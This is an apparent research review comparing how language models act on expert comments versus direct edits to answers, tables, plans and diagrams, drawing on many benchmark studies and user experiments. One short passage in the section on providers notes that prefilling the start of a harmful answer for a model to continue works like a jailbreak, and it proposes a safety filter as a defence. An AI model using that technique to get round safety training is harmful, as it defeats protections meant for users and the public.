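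The content of the feedback mattered even more than whether it came as comments or edits. In a further test, the agent gave only diagnostic feedback, saying what was wrong but not how to fix it. Qwen's final accuracy on GPQA was 15.9% with diagnostic comments and 23.0% with edits based on the same incomplete feedback, compared with 46.0% with the usual comments. In the puzzles, where the agent now said only that a cell did not contain a certain value, Qwen had solved 1.7% after five rounds of comments and 4.9% after five rounds of edits, compared with 35.6% and 67.2% when the feedback included the correct values. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that diagnostic comments take more rounds, and it also applies to edits if the person making them doesn't know the right value.

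### Following the cells of a grid

Choi and colleagues applied their cell measures of collateral change, uptake and propagation to ZebraLogic, because final answers don't show what the model did with a correction. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose residents differ in attributes such as name, drink and hobby, and the model must fill in a grid. A program writes the feedback from a template, such as "Name of House 2 is Eric, not Alice". This feedback is prescriptive and leaves nothing to interpret. In the edit condition, an agent corrects the wrong value wherever it occurs in the model's reasoning and removes the steps that depend on it. The agent keeps the other steps, since they may still be valid, and the model continues from the edited reasoning.

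In an invented puzzle with three houses, the correct solution is Eric, tea and chess in house 1; Alice, milk and golf in house 2; and Peter, water and painting in house 3. The table shows a model's answer before and after feedback on two cells, the drink in house 1 and the name in house 2.

| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eric → Eric | milk → milk | chess → chess |
| 2 | Peter → Alice | tea → tea | golf → painting |
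| 3 | Alice → Peter | water → water | painting → golf |

- **Correct cells kept.** Five cells were right before the feedback: Eric, chess, golf, water and painting. Three of them still are, so the share is 60%.
- **Flagged cells corrected.** The model fixed the name in house 2 but ignored the drink in house 1, so the share is 50%.
- **Unflagged errors corrected.** The feedback did not mention the drink in house 2 or the name in house 3. The model fixed the name, so the share is again 50%.

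The grid has five correct cells out of nine both before and after. Plain accuracy would suggest that the model had done nothing.

With comments, models kept more of their correct cells over the ten turns (the first measure), but carried out fewer of the corrections they received between the fifth and ninth turns (the second). The third measure was low after the first few turns. Choi and colleagues describe this as an early phase in which models accept feedback but also disturb correct cells, followed by a later phase in which they resist any change. They found no significant link between uptake and the number of errors left, which counts against the idea that only the hardest cells remained.

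Models corrected more of the flagged cells in the later turns, and more of the unflagged errors throughout, under edit with continuation than with comments. But in the early turns they kept fewer correct cells and corrected fewer flagged ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the reasoning left in place may still contain unflagged errors. When the feedback covered every wrong cell, models usually kept more correct cells and corrected more flagged ones with edits from the start.

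Edits and comments differed most in the last few cells. After nine rounds of comments, Qwen had 93.5% of cells right but had completed only 69.0% of the puzzles. With edits, it had 97.7% of cells right and had completed 92.2% of the puzzles. The completion rate would matter more to an expert who needs a fully correct table.

### Testing the inference to real experts

Choi and colleagues conclude that editing errors directly is a more natural and effective way for experts to work with language models. The experiments support part of this conclusion by showing that small models reach more correct answers when a capable assistant corrects a passage and the model continues from it.

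Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found only 40.6% of the assistant's edits suitable on MATH-hard and 53.9% on ZebraLogic. On MATH-hard, a third of the edits applied only part of the feedback, and another 18% deleted reasoning that was still valid. On ZebraLogic, the most common fault, found in 40% of edits, was leaving in text that depended on the error. Under 2% of edits rewrote too much, so the assistant was not solving whole problems itself.

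Choi and colleagues expect human experts to make cleaner edits, which would make the advantage larger in practice. They may be right, but an expert could also write better comments than the feedback agent, which would improve both conditions. The 40% of edits that failed to update dependent text are a bad sign for tables and plans, where an expert would have to trace the same kind of dependencies that GPT-5-mini often missed. The paper also reports a study with 15 human participants, which is better evidence on this point than any simulation.

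With comments, models kept over 90% of correct cells, and the larger models generally kept more of them with comments than with edits. These results fit poorly with Choi and colleagues' first explanation for the failure of comments, that a model rewriting its whole answer may overwrite reasoning that was already correct. The advantage of editing must come mostly from uptake in later turns and from the correction of unflagged errors.

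Losing even a few percent of correct cells is serious for a table. If a model kept 90% of correct cells each time it regenerated the trial table, one regeneration would spoil about five of the 47. The earlier calculation assumed a 1% loss. A puzzle grid isn't a good guide to the true rate, though, because a model solving a puzzle works out every cell afresh, while a model revising a table can copy most of it.

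### When good comments fail

The first evidence that strong models also struggle to use good feedback came from tasks in mathematics and general knowledge. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models on nine tasks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback after being given the correct answer and often the full solution too. The models had up to ten rounds to answer each question correctly.

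Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to sort the errors that Claude had still not corrected. Depending on the task, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance to feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

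"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these errors. The feedback explained the mistake but masked the final answer, so the model still had to finish the problem. No model scored above 20% when multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, most likely because the models couldn't do the calculation. The error categories did not include a separate one for models that accept the feedback but can't carry it out.

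Some of the failures to apply corrections seem to come from models repeating their earlier wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with one or two wrong options across several rounds, even though they could have tried each option in turn. Jiang and colleagues got better results by generating 25 answers each time and discarding any that the model had already given, though accuracy still fell short of the target. They found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also failed on different questions.

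### The cost of a conversation

A conversation can lower a model's performance even when nobody corrects anything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. In over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance across six tasks was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Putting all the fragments in one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the wording of the fragments does not explain the drop.

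Structured output got much worse, with GPT-4.1's score for writing database queries falling from 93.0 to 46.0. Across tasks, most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best-case performance fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled.

The simulated user only added information and never said that an answer was wrong, so this was not a test of correction. But Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose a complete answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. An expert is in a similar position when telling a model, after it has filled in the trial table, that the review counts only participants who finished. Repeating all the requirements in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the full instruction at the start.

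Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability. Training results also suggest that models have the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained each model to answer instructions given in pieces, using its own answers to the same instructions given in full. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

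The model's own earlier replies are another possible cause of the loss. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) examined their effect and found that the overall loss is relatively large for database queries and calls to other software, and smallest for summaries. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models on questions about videos. For all three, removing or hiding the model's earlier replies raised accuracy about as much as having a user who knew the answer reject its mistakes. This suggests that faulty text in the context lowers accuracy, and that an interface could remove it without asking anyone to edit.

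### Has the problem shrunk?

Large models have become good at acting on a complete list of faults. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. After each attempt, the feedback listed the criteria the model had failed. By the fifth turn, most commercial models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Choi and colleagues used, improved by only 28.7 points. Without any feedback, GPT-5 scored 29.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.3, so the models mainly had trouble identifying what was wrong.

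These conditions favoured the models because the comments repeated the scoring criteria. Few experts could produce so complete a list. Current models did less well in tests with more varied feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Of 842 revisions, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% were unhelpful. Some models resubmitted their previous attempt unchanged, and some revisions dealt with every comment but broke a requirement that the previous version had met.

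How well a model answers is also a poor predictor of how well it revises. On one programming benchmark in the same study, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts. When the models were instead told which tests each attempt had failed, the gap was 51.7 points. On a benchmark of complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. An expert choosing a model for work that needs many corrections should therefore test how well it makes them.

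Models still often break earlier work when people repeatedly ask them to change the same part of an artefact. *FronTalk* (2026) tested 20 models that built websites over several turns of instructions. The models lost earlier features at rates between 4.3% and 44.6%, typically because several instructions had changed the same component.

Models also still repeat outdated content, though the best ones do so less often. In *The Cost of Conversation*, when new evidence had just ruled out an answer, 14 open models repeated it 29.0% to 65.0% of the time. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so 14.7% to 29.4% of the time. No user had told these models that they were wrong, so an explicit comment might work better.

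But an explicit comment can repeat the content it rejects, and the model may then reuse it. A comment like "26 weeks, not 62" puts the wrong number into the conversation again, whereas typing over the number removes it from the artefact. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) looked at errors that ten models made only after a user had rejected a proposal or replaced a requirement. The rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 such errors (59.6%), and the replaced requirement in 201 of 649 (31.0%). These counts include mentions in explanations and code comments, so the old content did not necessarily cause the error.

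The 2026 tests measure how well models act on comments or new information, but none has an edit condition. Their results make it likely that a frontier model would close much of the gap that Choi and colleagues found in small models, at least when comments are clear and complete. It is unknown whether edit with continuation would still be better for the remaining errors.

### Who can continue from an edited answer

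Edit with continuation is possible with open-weight models because whoever runs the model controls all of its input. Choi and colleagues ran theirs with vLLM, a program for serving such models. They report that most commercial providers do not support edit with continuation.

A service that shows an edit box may not support direct editing of the model's context. Choi and colleagues point out that earlier tools for local editing still gave the model its whole previous response, so the error disappeared from the user's view but stayed in the model's context. If a model reasons privately before it answers, the user can edit only the answer and not the reasoning that led to it. This limit did not arise in the experiments, where the reasoning was part of the answer.

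Providers may also have safety reasons for withholding the feature. A user could write the start of a harmful answer and have the model finish it, which Choi and colleagues liken to a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. They suggest running each edit through a safety filter before the model resumes.

An expert whose provider does not support continuation can still send the corrected text back as a message. In the ablation, this alone raised Qwen from 46.0% to 61.1%. The expert can also open a new conversation that contains all the requirements and the corrected artefact but none of the faulty versions. Laban and Hayashi's results make this look promising, though they tested it only with instructions, not half-corrected tables.

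## Simulated corrections of plans, schemas and diagrams

In most of the tests so far, a model that received a comment rewrote its whole answer. A study by He and colleagues compared this with rewriting only a selected part of a plan and with writing a list of edit operations.

### Three routes from a comment to a new plan

Each node in their plan graphs is a subtask with a description, an agent to carry it out, and named inputs and outputs. Each edge takes an output of one subtask to an input of another. One rule combines the formulas for edits and comments:

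P′ = update_plan(P<sub>0</sub>, mode, scope, Δ, S<sub>0</sub>)

P<sub>0</sub> is the plan before the correction and P′ the plan after it. The mode is structural for a direct edit and semantic for a comment. The scope is global if the correction applies to the whole plan, and targeted if the person has selected a part of it, S<sub>0</sub>. The correction itself is Δ, which is either a set of edit operations, Δ<sub>DM</sub> (for "direct manipulation"), or a text, Δ<sub>Text</sub>. The rule has three cases:

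| Mode and scope | New plan |
|---|---|
| Structural | P′ = apply_ops(P<sub>0</sub>, Δ<sub>DM</sub>) |
| Semantic, global | P′ = planner(P<sub>0</sub>, Δ<sub>Text</sub>) |
| Semantic, targeted | P′ = planner(S<sub>0</sub>, Δ<sub>Text</sub>) ⊕ (P<sub>0</sub> \ S<sub>0</sub>) |

As before, planner is the language model, apply_ops is ordinary code, and ⊕ fits the new part into the untouched remainder, P<sub>0</sub> \ S<sub>0</sub>. The revision fails unless the new part still accepts the inputs that arrive from outside it and produces the outputs that other subtasks need.

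The model regenerates the whole output after a global comment and only the selected part after a targeted one. For an edit list, the model turns the comment into operations, Δ<sub>LLM</sub>, which code then applies: P′ = apply_ops(P<sub>0</sub>, Δ<sub>LLM</sub>).

For tables and other data, such a list can be a JSON patch, which *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) describes as an ordered sequence of operations, each with an action (replace, add or remove), a path to the element, and the new content. In the trial table, the patch for the local error would replace the value at "row 7, follow-up" with 26.

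### One broken plan, three repairs

Suppose an invented plan calculates the share of participants who improved in a single trial. The correct version has five steps:

| Step | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find how many people enrolled | enrolled = 200 |
| 2 | Find how many dropped out | dropouts = 20 |
| 3 | Find how many finished and improved | improved = 90 |
| 4 | Subtract dropouts from enrolled | finished = 180 |
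| 5 | Divide improved by finished | share = 50% |

The broken version lacks step 4, so step 5 never receives the number who finished. The expert writes, "Add a step that subtracts dropouts from enrolled, and pass the result to step 5."

In **full regeneration**, the model rewrites all five steps and their four connections. It may add step 4 correctly but shorten step 3 to "Find how many improved". If five of the dropouts also improved, the share becomes 95 of 180, or about 53%, though the plan still looks correct.

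**Regeneration of a selected part.** The expert selects step 5 and writes, "Add a step before this one that works out how many finished." The model receives only step 5 and its connections to the rest. The new step needs the outputs of steps 1 and 2, but no edge carries them into the selected part, and the model cannot add one because the connections to the rest must stay unchanged. Steps 1 to 3 keep their exact wording, but the new step lacks the numbers it needs for the subtraction. The expert should have selected steps 1, 2 and 5 together.

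**Edit list.** The model writes four operations: add step 4, connect step 1 to it, connect step 2 to it, and connect it to step 5. The other tasks cannot change, but every operation must be correct, and step 4 must be added before anything is connected to it. If each operation independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all four would be correct about 81% of the time, compared with 95% for a change that takes one operation, such as editing a description.

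### Results for 1,150 broken plans

He and colleagues built their benchmark from 200 correct plans, each with at least five subtasks and five edges. Fifty are for school-level mathematics problems, and the rest are for questions that require looking up several facts. The researchers introduced errors into these plans to produce 1,150 faulty versions, and for each one generated a comment describing how to undo the error. The seven types of repair were adding a subtask, changing a subtask's description, changing its agent, merging consecutive subtasks, merging parallel subtasks, splitting a subtask into consecutive ones, and splitting a subtask into parallel ones. The planner was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

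Besides plan stability, their check for collateral change, they measure graph edit distance and execution accuracy. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that would turn the repaired plan into the correct one, so 0 means the structure is right. Execution accuracy is the share of repaired plans that produce the right final answer when the agents run them.

The mathematics plans were the only ones for which He and colleagues reported execution accuracy or tested edit lists. None of these plans was suitable for the two kinds of split, which left five repairs with 50 broken plans each, or 250 in total. Of the 250 edit lists, 53 contained an invalid operation. The published accuracies exclude these, but the last column below counts them as failures. All figures are percentages.

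| Repair | Full regeneration | Selected part | Selected part, whole plan visible | Edit list, valid lists only | Edit list, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a subtask | 86 | 13 | 38 | 27 | 22 |
| Change a description | 86 | 90 | 88 | 91 | 78 |
| Change an agent | 86 | 80 | 72 | 86 | 86 |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 86 | 86 | 90 | 37 | 20 |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 76 | 2 | 40 | 17 | 12 |
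| Average | 84.0 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 43.6 |

Full regeneration did much better than edit lists on average, but nearly all of its lead came from adding and merging subtasks. Those repairs take several coordinated operations. Much as in the worked example, He and colleagues attribute the edit lists' failures to small mistakes that compound, because later operations depend on keeping track of what earlier ones did. The two methods tied on agents. On descriptions, edit lists trailed full regeneration by 78% to 86%, or led by 91% to 86% if seven invalid lists are excluded.

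A score of 86% may be close to the best any repair could achieve. When the edit lists changed an agent, they restored the structure of every plan exactly, and the descriptions matched too. But 14% of these plans still gave a wrong answer, probably because the agents that carry out the plans ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. If so, full regeneration made almost no harmful mistakes of its own on four of the five repairs.

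Full regeneration changed a few subtasks that it should have left alone. Across all 1,150 plans, stability ranged from 97.3% for parallel merges to 100% for parallel splits. The earlier calculation for the trial table assumed that regeneration spoils 1% of correct cells, which is within the range of changes seen here, although a changed subtask is not necessarily wrong.

Regenerating only the selected part necessarily left everything else intact, but it often damaged the structure inside the selection. When the comment asked only for a different agent, the average graph edit distance was 0.62, compared with 0.005 for full regeneration. When it asked for a new subtask, the distances were 1.92 and 0.57. Showing the model the whole plan while it rewrote the selected part raised execution accuracy from 54.5% to 65.7%.

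Letting the model change the connections at the edge of the selection reduced accuracy to 18.7% and raised the average distance after a parallel split from 0.16 to 17.18. The prototype's automatic merge button restored 86% of the plans with consecutive merges but none of those with parallel merges.

### What the plan benchmark cannot settle

The 55.3% for edit lists comes from operations that a model wrote without seeing their effect, so it doesn't measure direct editing. A person who edits a graph by hand sees each change as it happens and would probably notice a subtask with a missing connection. The 13-person study by He and colleagues is better evidence about hand edits.

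Global and targeted comments differed in wording as well as in how much of the plan the model saw and rewrote, which weakens the comparison between them. Comments on the whole plan named the node to change, while comments on a selected part used phrases like "this step". The comparison between full regeneration and edit lists is fairer because the comments named the node in both conditions.

Each plan also had only one fault, and the comment prescribed exactly the right repair. He and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced by itself, with GPT-5.4 simulating the expert. Many of these plans had several interrelated defects, mostly wrong connections and mismatched inputs and outputs. Commenting on the whole plan led to a right answer for 20 of the 51 plans. Selecting a part and commenting on that did so for only one, partly because the simulated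 expert first had to find the faulty part. The test did not include edit lists.

Stronger planners make fewer such mistakes. Given the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 faulty or unreadable plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

### Why the design of the operations matters

An edit list has to state where each change goes, and models are much better at some ways of specifying the location than others. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models were far less accurate when they used line numbers to locate changes to program code than when they wrote out the full code. Printing the line numbers next to the code did not solve the problem.

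Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, tested newer models on local errors. Each of the 83 tasks was to change one value in a configuration file for cloud software, and Davineni ran each task five times. When models rewrote the whole file, the results depended almost entirely on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash made only the requested change in 2.4% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 97.6%. The unrequested changes that make rewriting a whole file risky have therefore become rare in at least one strong model. They were still unpredictable, as Sonnet 5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on six of the 83 tasks. About 80 of the tasks used the same file, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

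Davineni also had the models write diffs, which are lists of lines to remove and insert. When a program applied Sonnet 5's diffs strictly, only 2.7% worked, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A program that ignored the line numbers and looked for the matching text applied 67.5% of them correctly and never put a change in the wrong place. A more tolerant standard tool accepted 96.4% of the diffs, but 14% of those it accepted produced a wrong file without warning, which is worse for an expert than an error message.

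In the most reliable method, which used no line numbers or rewritten text, a program received the name of a setting and its new value, found the old value in the file and replaced only that. It was correct in all 415 runs. But Davineni supplied the right name and value each time, so the result shows only that code can apply a correctly specified edit. The model still has to work out which edit the comment calls for.

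Structural errors are easier to correct when one operation makes all the changes that have to happen together. *BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2025) gave models five functions for editing diagrams of business processes: add, delete, move or update an element, and redirect a branch. When the model deletes an element, the program reconnects the neighbouring ones. The study used 40 change requests to compare these functions with having the model rewrite the whole diagram file. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 50% of the requests with the functions and 8% by rewriting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 85% either way. The functions also cut the average waiting time from 36 to 20 seconds.

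These results seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, where edit lists did worst on structural repairs. The functions may explain part of the difference, since they spare the model some bookkeeping. But some of the gain in this test may come from the different file formats the two routes used, and from a checker that sent faulty edits back to the model for another try.

### Critiques of a table's columns

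Choosing the columns of a table is more open than the repairs described so far, which had one right answer. Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, studied tables that compare research papers. A table's schema is its set of columns, each with a name, a definition and a format for its values. The researchers used the columns of 2,228 tables from published papers as the reference. GPT-4o received the titles and abstracts of the papers being compared, along with a question that the table should answer, and proposed a schema.

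A model then wrote a critique of the schema, and GPT-4o used it to revise the schema. The score rises with columns that match the reference and falls with extra ones. It is useful only for comparison, because it sums results across looser and stricter definitions of a match.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| First schema | 0.267 |
| Revised after a critique by a model that saw the reference | 0.307 |
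| Revised after a critique by a model that did not | 0.263 |
| One column added by a small trained model | 0.279 |
| One column removed by a small trained model | 0.274 |

GPT-4o was clearly able to use a good critique but had trouble writing one. Of 25 critiques it wrote without the reference, six were too generic, five rested on faulty reasoning and five contained factual errors. One was a request for a column on the problems of smart sensors, which an existing column covered. Small models trained only to add or remove a column gave more consistent improvements without any critique.

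Padmakumar and colleagues tried asking the critic for a paragraph covering every fault, a set of general rules, or a list of additions, removals and changes. None of these worked as well as asking for a single edit to correct the largest error. Larger edits did better when the critic could see the reference, but worse on the test examples, where it could not. This is probably because a critic without the reference is often wrong, and a longer critique gives it more chances to be wrong.

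An expert who knows which columns the table needs is closer to the critic with the reference, so these experiments give that expert no reason to avoid asking for several changes at once. The advice to ask for one small change makes more sense when the error is unclear and the expert is partly guessing too.

### Comments that pile up

Experts usually comment more than once, and later comments can conflict with earlier ones. *CRAFTER* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws scientific figures and improves them in up to three rounds, with a model as critic. If the system simply appended each criticism to its instructions, one round might add "enlarge the title" and the next "reduce white space", and the image generator would have to reconcile the two.

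CRAFTER instead keeps a single specification of the figure. After each round, a model turns the critic's findings into typed edits (operations from a fixed list, such as adding a layout constraint or resizing a named element). The system applies these edits to the specification in place, then writes its next instructions from the updated specification.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 292 figures from research papers. Another model compared each result with the paper's original figure, scoring 100 for a win, 50 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The full system averaged 50.3. When free-text corrections replaced the typed edits, the average fell to 41.4, the largest drop from removing any of the four components they tested. The score for faithfulness to the paper fell from 38.2 to 27.2.

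The typed edits change only the description of the figure. The image generator then redraws the whole picture, so parts that were right can change. In a companion tool that converts the pictures into editable files, about 30% of refinement rounds scored lower than the round before. Both systems therefore keep the best version so far and return to it if a later one is worse.

Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) directly measured what happens as comments accumulate in *PaperBanana-Interact*. They listed 3,518 requirements for the same 292 diagrams, about 12 each, based on what the original authors had drawn. Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated a user who looked at each draft, picked one or three unmet requirements and asked for them in casual language, for up to five rounds.

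They compared three ways of acting on the comments. In one, an image model edited the latest picture. In another, a language model revised the written description and an image model redrew the diagram from it. The third, PaperBanana-Interact, also works from a description, but a critic checks each new version against the latest request, all earlier ones and the source paper, and can trigger up to ten further revisions before the user sees the result. All three started from the same drafts, which scored 50.3 for quality on the scale used for CRAFTER. In each cell below, the first number is for one request per round and the second is for three.

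| Method | Requests met at once (%) | Met requests later lost (%) | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model edits the picture | 56.2 / 59.8 | 19.0 / 22.9 | 19.0 / 18.3 |
| Revised description, redrawn | 68.6 / 71.0 | 18.8 / 19.1 | 47.1 / 42.6 |
| PaperBanana-Interact | 77.2 / 79.6 | 12.6 / 13.0 | 61.2 / 54.5 |

In the two simpler methods, later rounds undid about a fifth of the requests that had succeeded. For example, one user had "U-Net:" added in front of two labels, but the prefix disappeared when later comments changed the style of the same boxes. The extra checking reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. With one internal pass instead of ten, PaperBanana-Interact undid 16.8% of the requests it had met, and its quality score was only 43.5.

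In all three methods, uptake was slightly higher with three requests at once than with one, but the final diagrams were of lower quality. Experts can therefore group their comments if they mainly need every correction made, but may do better to give them one at a time if they also care about the overall design.

Giving the system more of the conversation history involves a similar tradeoff. PaperBanana-Interact normally works from a written summary of earlier versions. When it also received all the earlier pictures, it undid slightly fewer of the requests it had already met (11.6%), but the share of new requests it met immediately fell from 77.2% to 73.5%.

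Wu and colleagues repeated the main test of their system five times, and the quality score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. CRAFTER's comparison of typed edits with free text was a single run, but it used the same figures and quality measure, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8.9-point gap.

Unlike real authors, the simulated user has a fixed list of requirements, taken from a finished diagram. Wu and colleagues also asked 14 researchers to create a diagram for one of their own papers by commenting on drafts, using the method that revises the description and redraws. In 11 of the 14 sessions, at least one revision introduced a new problem, but the average satisfaction rating still rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5. In the simulation, the same method had lowered the quality score. In nine sessions, people made at least one request because a draft had given them a new idea, and a benchmark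 with fixed requirements doesn't count meeting such requests as an improvement.

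## User experiments that gave each person one form

Simulated experts don't get tired, and writing a comment takes them no effort. To find out what each form of feedback requires of people, several research groups have assigned each participant one way of making corrections and compared the results.

### Clicks, commands and sentences

In *Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs*, Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz (2025) had people correct small knowledge graphs, diagrams with labelled nodes for things and labelled edges for the relations between them. Participants had to make each graph match a photograph shown beside it. The researchers used photographs instead of written instructions so that participants would have to use their own words.

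One group edited directly by clicking on a node or edge, choosing an operation from a pop-up menu and typing any new label. A second group typed commands that followed fixed patterns, such as "Rename X to Y". The third group could write the same commands or describe the photograph, as in "person is holding poles". The second and third groups were both giving descriptive feedback, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, interpreted what they typed. The commands are prescriptive comments in a rigid form. A description of the photograph is looser, since the model has to work out which nodes and edges the description calls for.

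The experiment had a 3×2×3 design:

| Factor | Levels | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Clicking, commands, free language | One per person |
| Graph size | Small (4–5 nodes, 3–4 edges), large (7–8 nodes, 6–7 edges) | Everyone did 12 graphs of each size |
| Starting state | 20–30% wrong, 50–60% wrong, empty | Everyone did 8 graphs of each kind |

Eighty-nine people took part online for extra course credit. The researchers excluded eight whose accuracy fell below 80% on four of the 24 graphs, and five more who had more than three unusually long response times. Of the remaining 76, 25 clicked, 25 used commands and 26 used free language. All were students on computing courses, with a median age of 20.

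The main measure was the number of differences between the first and final versions of a graph, divided by the time taken. A second measure divided the same number by the number of actions the participant took, counting each mouse operation or submitted text as one action. The table compares the methods using Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect.

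| Comparison | Changes per unit of time | Changes per action |
|---|---|---|
| Free language over clicking | 2.31 | 5.48 |
| Commands over clicking | 1.41 | 3.33 |
| Free language over commands | 0.90 | 2.15 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The researchers first converted the measurements to ranks because the raw data did not suit the usual tests. A d of 2.31 therefore shows how clearly the groups differed, not how many more changes people made per minute. Changes per action are a poor measure of effort, because writing a 15-word sentence and adding a single node each count as one action.

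The graph's starting state had no significant effect on speed by itself, but it affected which method was fastest. Commands were not significantly faster than clicking on empty graphs, but they were much faster on graphs that were 50–60% wrong (d = 1.46 for small graphs and 1.86 for large ones). Free language did best on large empty graphs, where there was most to add. It was much faster than commands there (d = 1.63), but the two did not differ significantly on large graphs that already had content.

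### Why language won

A participant could make many changes with one sentence. If a participant writes that a person is holding poles, wearing a hat and wearing a jacket, the model adds four nodes and three edges. A participant who edits by clicking needs seven operations to get the same result, each with its own menu and label, and must also select the two nodes that each edge joins.

Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz acknowledge that their graphical editor may have inflated the advantage of language because it allowed only one step at a time. A better editor might let people select several nodes at once or copy part of a graph. The experiment therefore shows that language works better than a basic graph editor. The result does not carry over to every artefact, since direct editing worked better in a map-making experiment.

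People made changes faster with commands than by clicking, even on graphs that were 20–30% wrong. The researchers had expected clicking to do better when a graph needed only a few corrections. If the 20–30% refers to nodes and edges together, a small graph of this kind had about two faults. The result is some evidence against the prediction that direct editing is faster for local errors.

This isn't strong evidence, though. The researchers subtracted the time the model took to process each text, which averaged 2.43 seconds. That hardly matters for a long sentence, but it can change which method is faster for a single fix. If renaming a node took seven seconds by mouse and six by command (invented figures), adding the wait to the command time would make the mouse faster. Participants could also add details from the photograph that nobody had marked as missing, so they could make many more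 than two changes to a graph with only two faults.

The measure's main limitation is that it counts changes whether or not they were right. Most probably were, since participants had to pass the accuracy check and those who typed used the undo command in only 2.8% of trials. But participants could undo only the changes they noticed. These graphs started with at most 15 nodes and edges, and the interface showed the latest change in red, so participants would miss few unintended changes. They might miss many in a graph of several hundred nodes.

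In the free-language group, 51% of inputs were commands, which people tended to use to change something already in the graph. He et al. saw a similar preference in their study of plans, where nearly all comments were prescriptive. People seem to give commands when repairing something, rather than the descriptions they use when building it.

### Correcting descriptions of videos

Some of the same researchers later measured the quality of feedback as well as its speed. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) showed participants short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were entirely wrong. Each participant used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no when asked if the description was correct, marking the wrong words, replacing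 the wrong words, or writing free text.

The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their average quality scores were below 60%. The remaining 136 had a median age of 20 and received extra course credit, so most were presumably students. Nobody needed special knowledge to see whether a person in a video was carrying books, so the experiment is a fair test of effort, but it doesn't test the hardest part of an expert's work, which is knowing the right value.

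Three people scored the feedback by dividing each description into components. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the person, the action, the object and the place. A participant earned a point for each component that they rightly kept, corrected or removed, and the score was the number of points divided by the number of components. Suppose the object in the video is really a blanket:

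| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers "no" | 1 |
| Answers "yes" | 0 |
| Marks "pile of clothes" as wrong | 4/4 = 1 |
| Replaces "pile of clothes" with "blanket" | 4/4 = 1 |
| Writes "A person puts a blanket on the floor by the bed" | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Misses the error when marking, replacing or writing | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Free text scored highest overall. It beat word replacement by a moderate margin (d = 0.59) and beat marking errors (d = 0.79) and yes/no answers (d = 0.83) by larger ones. Free text and word replacement both took far longer than the two simpler methods, but their times did not differ significantly from each other.

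The scores are hard to compare across methods. Free text and word replacement could earn more than 1 for accurate extra details, which were easier to add in free text. People also earned points for leaving correct words alone. The main analysis covered only descriptions with errors. If every description had four components, someone who marked nothing would still average 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.53. Someone who answered "yes" every time would get 0. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues accept that their scoring affects the absolute values, and put more weight on how each method's scores changed over time.

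Treating free text as descriptive feedback is also a problem because participants in that group could rewrite the description. In the researchers' own example, the feedback on "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" is a corrected sentence, "Person carries paper towels up the stairs." In practice, the experiment largely compared two kinds of direct editing, replacing a few words and retyping the sentence. No model applied the feedback while participants watched, so the scores don't measure uptake or collateral change.

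### The last quarter of the session

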